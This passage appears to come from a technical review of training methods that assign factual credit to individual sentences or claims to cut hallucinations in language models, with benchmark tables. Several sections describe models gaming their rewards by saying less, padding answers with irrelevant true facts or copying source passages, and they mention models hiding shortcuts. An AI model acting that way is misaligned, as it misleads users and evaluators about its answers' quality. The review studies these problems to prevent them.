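Training on ordinary preferences raised the share of sentences with no detected factual error from 74.9 to 78.1 percent, and training on the three separate rewards raised it to 81.6 percent. These figures come from the factual reward model, but human checkers also found fewer factual errors with the separate rewards. The two training methods differed in what they rewarded as well as where they placed the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much placement mattered.

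A true explanation and a false year in the same sentence also still share one verdict.

### Leaving sentences out of the update

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept DPO's pairs of responses but left some sentences out of the update. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question several times, and a model called ANAH-v2 labeled every sentence as factually correct or not. The response with the largest share of correct sentences became the preferred one, and the response with the smallest share the rejected one.

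Suppose the preferred response explains the collapse correctly in three sentences but gives the wrong year, 1942, in a fourth. The rejected response gives the correct year, 1940, but gets three other facts wrong. DPO makes 1942 more likely and 1940 less likely. Mask-DPO drops both year sentences from the sum of log-probabilities, so it makes only the three true sentences in the preferred response more likely and only the three false ones in the rejected response less likely.

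Two evaluators scored the results on questions about topics that were not in the training data. ANAH-v2 counts sentences without errors, while FactScore splits each answer into individual facts and counts the correct ones.

| Training | ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% |

Masking added 9.1 points by the first measure but only 2.1 by the second. Because ANAH-v2 also labeled the training data, the model may have learned partly to write sentences that ANAH-v2 accepts. The two scales aren't directly comparable, though, since one sentence can contain several facts. By both measures, masking accounts for about a third of the total improvement over the untrained model.

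Mask-DPO would make false claims rarer even if ordinary DPO never spread any, so comparing the two is not a clean version of the hitchhiking test proposed earlier. Suppose the false year "1942" is equally common in preferred and rejected responses. DPO raises its probability when it appears in a preferred response and lowers it when it appears in a rejected one, and these effects roughly cancel. Mask-DPO removes only the increases, so the false year becomes less likely. Part of the benefit of masking therefore comes from an added penalty on false sentences.

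### Smaller units and reversed signs

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared units of different sizes more directly in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. In their method, RLFH, the model splits its own answers into statements, checks them against Wikipedia and rates how informative each one is. The researchers gave this feedback to PPO as one total for the response, a reward for each sentence, or a reward for each statement. The table shows the average FactScore on three sets of questions.

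| Placement of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Whole response | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Each sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Each statement | 66.8% | 68.6% |

Moving the feedback from whole responses to individual statements added 1.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama. The kind of feedback was the same each time, so these differences are good evidence that its placement matters. Some of Qwen's gain came from including less in its answers, which contained fewer correct statements as the units receiving feedback got smaller, whereas Llama's contained more.

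FSPO, Li and Ng's method, changes GRPO's advantages directly. A verifier decides whether the evidence supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. FSPO then reverses the sign of the advantage for contradicted sentences in responses with a positive advantage, and for supported sentences in responses with a negative one. In the earlier group of four bridge answers, A had an advantage of +1.41 and D had −1.41. With FSPO, a sentence in A giving the year as 1942 would get −1.41, and a sentence in D giving it as 1940 would get +1.41.

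Training with FSPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA from 38.2 to 58.4 percent. Xie and colleagues had less success with a smaller Qwen model, which scored 35.5 percent on the same test when trained with FSPO and 42.6 percent when trained with ordinary GRPO on the same training questions.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), one of two methods published under that name in February 2026, reduces misplaced credit without turning it into a penalty. If a response has a positive advantage, steps that rely only on the evidence needed for the question receive all of it, and other steps receive a fraction α. If the advantage is negative, steps that rely only on the needed evidence receive the fraction α of the penalty, and other steps receive all of it. With α at zero, a false step in a good response would get no credit, as in Mask-DPO. On three sets of questions that require combining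 facts, wrong answers fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points compared with earlier methods, and correct answers rose by 1.6 points.

The other FaithRL (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*) gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the verifier finds it supported and −1 if not, when the final answer is right. When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence, the method also has the model redo the reasoning from just before that sentence, and training compares the rewards of the original and new continuations. If the unsupported sentence made no difference to the answer, this comparison gives it no credit on average, so only the −1 discourages it.

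Nie and colleagues also asked whether there was any reason to penalize such sentences when the answers were right. They had GPT-5.2 turn unsupported statements from the reasoning into new questions about the same text. Two small models gave unsupported answers to 59 and 49 percent of these questions. These figures exaggerate the typical harm because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors out of every five. Even so, an error that is incidental to one question can affect the answer to another.

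### Blending the two kinds of credit

Reversing a sign on the word of a mistaken verifier does harm, so the method of Xie and colleagues, FARCA, makes the size of the change depend on how far it trusts the verdict. For each claim it computes

advantage = (1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

where A is the response's advantage, r is the verdict, from −1 for unsupported to +1 for supported, and w is the trust placed in it, from 0 to 1. If w is near 0 the claim keeps the response's advantage. If w is near 1 the verdict sets the sign, and the response's advantage sets only the size.

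To estimate w, FARCA removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the verdict changes a lot, it probably depended on that sentence, but if it hardly changes, it may have depended on something else, such as how plausible the claim sounds. In a small test with three verifiers, Xie and colleagues found that verdicts that depended more on the removed sentence were more often right.

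Suppose that, according to the evidence, the bridge fell in 1940, and the verifier gives "1942" in answer A a verdict of −0.9. Removing the sentence with the date changes the verdict to 0. With the settings Xie and colleagues used, w is then 0.98, and the year's advantage changes from +1.41 to −1.20. If removing the sentence had changed the verdict by only 0.1, w would be 0.43 and the year's advantage would stay positive, at +0.27.

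Xie and colleagues trained the same two small models on the same mix of math problems and factual questions as in their GRPO baselines. The table shows the Qwen model's average score on four tests of factual accuracy.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, same training questions | 23.2 |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | 23.6 |
| FARCA, credit spread over the sentence | 24.40 |
| FARCA, every verdict fully trusted | 24.43 |
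| FARCA | 25.36 |

Assigning credit to the exact words added about one point, and so did estimating how far to trust each verdict. FARCA also scored higher than GRPO on Llama, 20.6 to 18.0. These gains are modest, and part of them may have another cause. The Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.2 percent with FARCA and 53.2 percent with GRPO, a larger gap than on any of the factual tests. Both methods used ordinary GRPO for the math problems, so factual credit couldn't have acted on them directly. Whatever improved the math may also have helped with the factual questions.

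### Balancing penalties and rewards within a response

In FARCA and FSPO, the size of a claim's credit still depends on the response's advantage. BALTO, from Li and colleagues, doesn't use that advantage. It gives −1 to each token responsible for an unsupported claim and N⁻/N⁺ to each token of a supported claim, where N⁻ is the number of penalised tokens in the response and N⁺ is the number of rewarded ones. All other tokens get zero. BALTO is meant to penalise only the words that are wrong, so in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" it might penalise just "11.4%".

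In an answer with 4 false tokens and 100 supported ones, each false token gets −1, for a total of −4. Each supported token gets 4/100, or +0.04, for a total of +4.

The table compares what each method does with misplaced credit.

| Method | False claim in a response with advantage +1 | Supported claim in a response with advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1 | −1 |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | Between 0 and +1 | Between −1 and 0 |
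| FSPO | −1 | +1 |
| FARCA | Between −1 and +1 | Between −1 and +1 |
| BALTO | −1 | N⁻/N⁺, or 0 if nothing is false |

Unlike ordinary GRPO, BALTO can also act on a false claim that appears in every rollout of a group, because it doesn't need a rollout without the claim for comparison. Progress would still be slow at first. If the model gives 1942 with a probability of 99 percent, the factor 1 − p reduces each update on that token to a hundredth of its size.

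Under the balancing rule, however, a supported claim's credit still depends on the false claims around it. It earns credit only when the answer also contains false claims, and it earns more when there are more of them. With 20 false tokens instead of 4, each supported token would get +0.2, so a true statement about the twisting deck would be reinforced five times as strongly in the worse answer.

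Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a smaller model on three datasets. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on two of them: RAGTruth, which has varied tasks based on documents, and the set of financial questions from the earlier pilot. "Clean" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported claim. "As full" is the percentage that made at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer.

| Training | RAGTruth: clean | RAGTruth: as full | Financial: clean | Financial: as full |
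|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | – | 34.6 | – |
| GRPO, rewarding the share of supported claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO | 73.1 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 82.0 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |

BALTO clearly leads on RAGTruth, but on the financial questions it beats GRPO by only 0.8 points in clean answers. The financial percentages are all consistent with a test of 133 questions, which would make that gap a single answer. Training with a single score for the whole response had already removed most of the errors on both datasets when that score measured factual support.

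The model that counted unsupported claims in this table also supplied the training labels, but BALTO did well on some independent checks too. On a third dataset, where a fixed rule compared answers with a reference, BALTO's accuracy was 80.2 percent, against 74.4 percent for GRPO with the same factual reward. A separate judge model chose BALTO's answers over GRPO's about 63 percent of the time on both datasets in the table. With the smaller model, however, it chose GRPO's answers more often on the financial questions.

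### Are the updates less noisy?

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's if

4 × E[(N⁻)²] < T

where E[(N⁻)²] is the average of the squared number of false tokens and T is the length of the response. The example with 4 false tokens meets this condition, because 4 × 16 is 64 and the answer has at least 104 tokens.

Longer responses can fail to meet this condition. In the pilot with the financial questions, false tokens made up 2.77 percent of an average response. If every response had exactly that share, N⁻ would be 0.0277 × T, and the condition would hold only for responses shorter than about 326 tokens. In real responses the share varies, which raises the average square and lowers the limit. If half the responses had no false tokens and half had twice the average share, the limit would be about 163 tokens.

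The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so BALTO's updates can be steadier than GRPO's even when the condition isn't met. The proof covers the worst case, where the gradients of all the credited tokens point in the same direction and their fluctuations add together. If the gradients were unrelated, a 326-token response with 9 false tokens and 200 supported ones would give BALTO about 9 units of variance, compared with 326 for GRPO.

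In training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients averaged 0.020 in size, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the methods with one reward per response. Smaller gradients are not strong evidence of a better training signal by themselves, because dividing any update by ten would reduce its variance a hundredfold without reducing the noise relative to the useful part of the update. The stronger evidence is that BALTO reached higher scores in fewer training steps on all three datasets.

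### Saying less

A model can avoid penalties for false claims by making fewer claims. After training with Mask-DPO, the average number of incorrect facts in Llama's biographies fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Many readers would accept that trade, but the rise in FactScore from 30.3 to 39.4 percent doesn't show the loss of correct facts.

Penalties alone don't give the best accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed BALTO's reward for supported tokens, the share of financial answers as full as the untrained model's fell from 57.9 to 36.1 percent, and the share of clean answers fell from 92.5 to 78.2 percent. The reward for supported tokens trains the model to write supported content in place of the errors.

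Qwen3-8B may have lost little detail, even though it scored only 57.9 percent for fullness. If the untrained model answered a question twice, either answer would be equally likely to contain more claims, so the second would match or exceed the first only a little more than half the time. The smaller model scored 42.1 percent on the financial questions, which suggests shorter or vaguer answers.

Wen and colleagues use the separate reward for informative statements to address the problem, but it helped only partly. Qwen answered 73 percent of requests for biographies before training and 59 percent afterwards.

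Gui and colleagues instead adjust the reward for the final answer to what the model could already do. The reward is y for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer a question that has an answer, and −x for a wrong answer, where x and y are the model's rates of correct and wrong answers before training. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above x/(x + y), which is how often the model was right before training when it gave an answer. For a model that began by answering 60 percent of questions correctly and 30 percent incorrectly, the threshold is 67 percent.

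### Padding with safe facts

Rewarding true claims creates the opposite incentive, since a model can increase its reward by adding facts that nobody asked for. In the bridge answer, it could add that Washington is a state, that bridges cross water and that November has 30 days.

Li and colleagues produced this effect by giving every supported token a fixed reward of +1. On the financial questions, 77.4 percent of answers were then as full as the untrained model's, but only 49.6 percent were free of unsupported claims, compared with 92.5 percent under the balanced rule. In the example with 4 false and 100 supported tokens, the fixed rewards total +100 and the penalties −4, so the model can gain far more reward by adding facts than by removing errors. The balanced rule prevents this by capping the total reward at the total penalty. A response with no false claims therefore gets no factual reward,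 even if it is padded.

Wu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they removed their relevance reward, which penalises irrelevant text. The average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, and the model copied large parts of the supplied passages. Copied text is nearly always supported by its source, so a factual reward does not penalise it. They kept the relevance reward for this reason, but raising its weight made answers shorter, less complete and less accurate, so developers have to balance relevance against completeness and accuracy.

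The verifier in Gui and colleagues' version of FaithRL accepts a step only if the step relies on evidence needed for the question, so padding counts against the model even when it is true. This works when a dataset specifies the needed evidence in advance. There is no such list for a request to explain why a bridge fell, and reasonable people would disagree about whether the year belongs on it.

### When the verifier is wrong

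Wu and colleagues' factual reward model classified 77.8 percent of sentences correctly. Its mistakes often involved sentences that reworded a passage instead of copying it. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn to copy passages.

Later verifiers are better but still make mistakes. For BALTO, human annotators checked 90 responses. The verifier caught 92.4 percent of the unsupported claims, but 18.7 percent of the claims it flagged were supported. It also missed 11.2 percent of claims when splitting the responses into claims, and it found 89.8 percent of the wrong tokens within the claims it correctly flagged. If these errors are independent, roughly three quarters of the wrong tokens receive a penalty.

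False alarms do more damage than missed errors. Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels for the financial questions in two ways.

| Labels | Clean answers | Answers as full as before |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| 20% of false tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% |
| 20% of supported tokens marked false | 76.5% | 43.4% |

This is because supported tokens are much more common than false ones. With 4 false and 100 supported tokens, missing 20 percent of the false ones removes about one penalty. Marking 20 percent of the supported ones as false adds 20 penalties, so five out of six penalties then fall on true content. For the same reason, penalizing every word of an unsupported claim, including the correct ones, lowered the share of clean answers to 82.4 percent.

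FARCA's trust weight is one defense, because it makes doubtful verdicts change the advantage less. Another would be to set a higher threshold for calling a claim false, which would miss more false claims but flag fewer true ones. The corruption experiment supports this choice, at least when most content is true.

In RLFH, the model judges its own statements, and Wen and colleagues warn that it could make an error and then approve it. In their tests, self-judging worked as well as or better than using a fixed copy of another model. Llama reached an average FactScore of 68.6 percent as its own judge, and between 66.3 and 67.9 percent with three fixed judges. The judge could read relevant Wikipedia text, which limits how far errors in what the model has learned can affect its judgments. Without that text, a model that had learned 1942 as the year the bridge fell would probably approve that date.

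### Claims that the evidence doesn't settle

Most of these methods depend on outside knowledge to detect errors, as *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) points out. If the documents supplied with the bridge question explain the twisting deck but never mention a date, the verifier cannot tell whether 1940 or 1942 is correct. The methods differ in how they treat a year that the verifier cannot check.

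BALTO counts any claim the documents don't support as false, so it penalizes either year. RLFH labels statements it can't verify "vague" rather than false, but still gives them a negative reward. Both penalties discourage invention, but also discourage true statements that go beyond the documents.

FSPO leaves a sentence with the response's advantage if its claim was not checked. If an explanation containing an unchecked year earns a high reward, training also reinforces the year, as in ordinary GRPO.

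FARCA falls between the two, perhaps unintentionally. When no evidence mentions a date, the verifier gives the date a low score, and removing one sentence of evidence doesn't change that score. FARCA treats the unchanged score as a sign that the verdict is unreliable. With a verdict of −1 and no change, its formula sets w to 0.31, and the claim keeps 38 percent of the response's advantage. A good explanation would therefore still reinforce an invented date that no document mentions, but a date that a document contradicts would be penalized.

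Giving unsettled claims an advantage of zero would avoid both problems. It would prevent them from receiving credit for other content, and it would not treat them as errors. The model would keep its existing tendency to generate 1942, as it does under a perfect division of the score.

A wider search for evidence could settle more claims. Li and colleagues suggest extending BALTO this way to questions that come without documents, but they haven't tested it. Search wouldn't help with opinions, predictions or private facts, and it can turn up inaccurate sources.

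The documents in ConFiQA, one of BALTO's own datasets, contain deliberately altered facts, and an answer counts as correct if it follows them. After training with BALTO, 97.5 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers contained only claims that these documents supported, up from 68.2 percent. If the document supplied with the bridge question gave the year as 1942, the same training would reward the model for repeating that year and penalize it for saying 1940.

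## Can false claims be reduced while keeping one reward per response?

Developers can subtract a penalty from the score of the whole response when a verifier recognizes an error, such as a wrong year. The verifier doesn't have to find the tokens that express the error, because every token shares the result, as in GRPO. Since the error now lowers the score, training works against it on average.

### A penalty for the wrong date

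Suppose the reward model takes one point off any answer that gives 1942 as the year the bridge fell. In the earlier group of four, answer A's score drops from 7 to 6 and its advantage from +1.41 to +1.15. Training still reinforces every token of A, including the false year. The correction comes from other groups, where the same explanation appears with 1940 and scores 7. Karpathy's Pong argument now applies to the year too, because the penalty makes the reward depend on it.

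The penalty needed depends on where the year appears. If the year follows the explanation, the false date now lowers the reward by exactly one point compared with answers that open the same way. Since 20 percent of detailed answers misdate the collapse, the earlier formula gives an expected push of 0.2 × 0.8 × (−1), or −0.16 per answer. A penalty of a tenth of a point would give −0.016, which is weaker but still discourages the false date. If the year comes first, the penalty must exceed the 0.69 points calculated earlier, so one point is enough but half a point isn't.

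Penalizing a false claim through a single reward for the whole response gives a noisy training signal. Suppose the model gives the false year 1942 in a tenth of its answers, and everything else in the answer varies the score with a standard deviation of about 2 points. With a one-point penalty, it takes roughly 200 answers for the expected push against 1942 to reach twice its random variation. With a half-point penalty, it takes about 740. A method that applied the penalty to the year alone would push against 1942 every time the model wrote it.

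GRPO needs fewer samples once the answers in a group are otherwise equally good, because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight such answers has the wrong year, its advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 0.01.

None of this helps if a false claim barely changes the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had a language model rate the overall quality of answers from 0 to 10. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1, which an extra paragraph of detail could easily outweigh. When they trained Qwen3-8B on such ratings, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 percent.

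### Why precision alone is a poor reward

Rewarding accuracy directly can make explanations worse. Suppose the reward for an answer about the bridge depends only on its date, with 1 for a right date and 0 for a wrong one. Detailed answers then average 0.8 and brief ones 0.95, so training favors the brief answers, which blame "high winds," over the detailed ones, which explain torsional flutter. The better explanation is discouraged because it appears more often with a wrong date, just as a false claim can be reinforced because it appears with a good explanation.

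*Learning to Reason for Factuality* predicts this problem with precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. An answer with a single true claim has the same perfect precision as one with fifty, and is much easier to write. Rewarding the number of true claims as well lets a model raise its score with true but irrelevant ones. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

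Their reward therefore has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. Llama-3.1-8B was first trained to imitate its own most accurate answers, then trained using GRPO with different versions of the reward. The table shows results averaged over six sets of questions.

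| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make these answers less detailed, possibly because of the 1 added to T, which means an answer with one true claim earns only 0.5 and an answer with nine earns 0.9. The answers did become less relevant, and rewarding detail made this worse. The main model was trained without the detail term. It still makes half as many unsupported claims, with one reward shared by all the tokens in each answer, although 10.9 points of its 23.1-point gain in precision came from the imitation stage.

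The formula can also favor responses with more false claims. Adding a claim raises F / (T + 1) on average whenever the claim's probability of being true is higher than the current ratio. At a ratio of 0.45, for example, adding a claim with a 40 percent chance of being false still raises the ratio on average. In an answer with 30 claims, replacing a false claim with a true one adds only 1/31, or about 0.03, while winning the judge's preference adds 0.1. A model could therefore score higher with three false claims if they win the judge's preference.

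### Rewarding what the answer should contain

A checklist of facts that a good answer should cover is harder to satisfy with padding. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, KLCF, that builds such a checklist from the model's own knowledge. Before training, the model answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims become the checklist. Both supported and refuted claims are used to train a small reward model that scores the truthfulness of any claim without looking it up. During reinforcement learning, each response receives one total reward based on how much of the checklist it covers, how accurately it does so, and how truthful its claims are on average.

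The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-14B under different weightings. Recall measures how many supported facts an answer contains, up to a cap.

| Reward | Recall, LongWiki | Precision, LongWiki | Preferred to the untrained model, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

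Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the most precise answers but cut recall by nearly half. The equal mixture maintained recall and raised precision by 12 points. Every version used GRPO with one reward per response, so the differences come from what was rewarded.

KLCF's checklist can include only facts that the model produced in those eight attempts. If none of the attempts gave 1940, the checklist contains no year for the collapse, and only the truthfulness model discourages the answer 1942.

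Wang and colleagues, whose coverage-only reward more than doubled the number of claims in Qwen3-4B's answers, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash write the checklists instead. They compared five rewards, keeping the prompts, judges and training settings fixed. In three of the rewards below, an answer earns "support" credit only if every sentence is supported. The mixtures add this credit to the other terms, so an answer with an unsupported sentence can still earn credit for coverage.

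| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported / coverage / claims | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: fully supported / coverage / claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% / 45.9% / 16.0 | 20.6% / 36.4% / 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% / 33.4% / 11.7 | 51.2% / 16.3% / 8.6 |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% / 48.0% / 23.0 | 49.9% / 45.7% / 17.3 |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% / 49.9% / 24.9 | 38.2% / 46.1% / 17.8 |

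In early runs with the support-only reward, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few updates, so Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones.

Much of the gain from support-only training came from the models making fewer claims. If claims are independent, as in the earlier estimate, the pass rates imply that about 93 percent of each model's claims were supported after this training, up from 91 and 92 percent before. With the three-part reward, the figure is about 95 percent for both models. These estimates are rough because the averages combine four very different tests, but they suggest that individual claims were at least as reliable with the three-part reward as with support-only training.

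For the DeepSeek model, support and coverage without the preference term looks best in the table. Wang and colleagues favor the three-part version because only it also improved on both untrained models at creative writing and at separate checklist tasks.

### Paying for "I don't know"

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reward factual accuracy in the reasoning that comes before an answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into facts and checks each one against a knowledge base, and the share that passes adds between 0 and 1 to the reward. A correct answer adds 2, a refusal adds 1 and a wrong answer subtracts 1. Following the required format adds 1, and breaking it subtracts 1. Ren and colleagues call this process supervision, but GRPO receives only the total, so a false step gets the same credit as the rest of the response.

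They tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 300 questions from SimpleQA. The last column follows from the other two.

| Reward | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Format | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| All three, but refusals lose a point | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

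The full reward cut wrong answers by 20 points, entirely because the model refused more often. It answered five questions correctly both before and after training. Most of the improvement came from rewarding refusals, since it disappeared when refusals were penalized by one point instead. The factual term cut wrong answers by only three more points on this test, and on a Chinese version the model made fewer errors without it. Used alone, the factual term left more wrong answers than the format reward did, perhaps because it gives no reward for reasoning that states no facts, which discourages a quick "I don't know".

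The factual term may have had more effect on the reasoning, where incidental false claims are more likely to appear. Ren and colleagues report that the share of supported facts in the reasoning rose steadily during training, but they used GPT-4o-mini for both the reward and the measurement.

### All or nothing

Chen and colleagues use a stricter, binary reward. A response earns 1 if a verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore earns as much as a correct answer. Chen and colleagues compared this reward with one based on the share of supported claims, using Qwen3-8B and the same training method for both.

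| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the claims the model stopped making were false. When the researchers made it guess on short questions instead of declining, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

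This is a much better result than Wang and colleagues got, and since both rewards are all-or-nothing, that feature can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' reward punished any unsupported sentence, whereas this one punishes only contradictions, so a true detail missing from the documents isn't penalized. The penalty for drifting from the original model also mattered. When Chen and colleagues weakened it, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10 percent.

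An all-or-nothing reward can make false claims incidental again. If an answer already contains one contradiction, adding the wrong year, "1942", doesn't lower its reward further. The average penalty for the wrong year is therefore the probability that the rest of the answer contains no contradictions. That penalty is 0.63 when the answer makes nine other claims, each 95 percent reliable, but only 0.05 when it makes 29 others, each 90 percent reliable. The penalty is weakest in long, unreliable answers, where it is most needed.

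### A penalty that waits

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, describe a medical model whose factual penalty depends on how good the rest of the answer is:

reward = task score + λ × factual penalty

The task score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a list of medical criteria. The factual penalty is minus the weighted share of claims that a search-based verifier refutes or can't confirm. Repeated versions of a claim count once, so padding a response with them doesn't dilute the penalty. The penalty is multiplied by λ, which is 0.007 at a task score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.993 at 0.95. λ rises with the task score so that the model can learn medicine first and be penalized for errors once it is competent.

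| Model | Score on HealthBench | Refuted claims | Unconfirmed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With it | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

Errors fell by almost half, while performance dropped by about one point. In a separate comparison that started from an earlier checkpoint, training on the task score alone made false claims more common. A constant penalty reduced them about as much as the variable penalty did, but it greatly lowered the task score.

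The researchers also tested whether the model's claims matched what it appeared to know when they probed it directly. After training with the penalty, a larger share of the remaining false claims matched the model's mistaken beliefs. The penalty seems to have mainly reduced errors where the model contradicted what it had stored, such as writing 1942 when it had stored 1940, and it taught the model few new facts.

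The multiplier can give an answer with a higher task score a lower reward, though. If a fifth of an answer's weighted claims are false, the formula gives it 0.785 for a task score of 0.8 but only 0.715 for a task score of 0.9, because nearly the whole penalty applies at the higher score. Below a task score of 0.75, λ almost vanishes, so a false claim again has little effect on the reward.

### A separate reward for owning up

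OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the OpenAI researchers explain that they reward the report only for honesty and let the model keep whatever reward its original answer earned.

The second condition removes a reason to hide mistakes, but it also means a confession wouldn't stop training from reinforcing "1942". Developers could learn from the confession that the year was doubtful, but a model that treated 1942 as the year the bridge fell would not report it as a mistake.

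### Does placement still matter?

Changing what a whole-response reward measures can clearly make false claims much rarer. None of the studies in this section tested whether the same factual reward would work better if applied to individual claims.

Wen and colleagues' experiment with RLFH made a fair comparison. For both models, moving the feedback from whole responses to single statements improved accuracy more than introducing the feedback had. BALTO's comparison with GRPO suggests the opposite, since the factual reward both methods shared had already removed most of the errors. FARCA's GRPO baseline had no factual reward, so the gap between them can't separate the effect of adding factual feedback from the effect of making it finer-grained.

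*Baichuan-M3* compared two ways of penalizing repeated questions in medical interviews. Subtracting a penalty from the whole interview's reward reduced repetition but made the questioning much less logical, apparently because sound questions lost credit along with the repeated ones. The other method, SPAR, penalizes only the exchange at fault. If an interview earns 0.8 and the group averages 0.6, its ordinary exchanges are 0.2 above average. A repeated question keeps a tenth of the reward, or 0.08, which puts it 0.52 below average. SPAR reduced repetition and the questioning stayed coherent. A step-level penalty for false claims might have the same advantage, but detecting a false date requires a verifier that knows the right one, whereas repeated questions can be found from the transcript alone.
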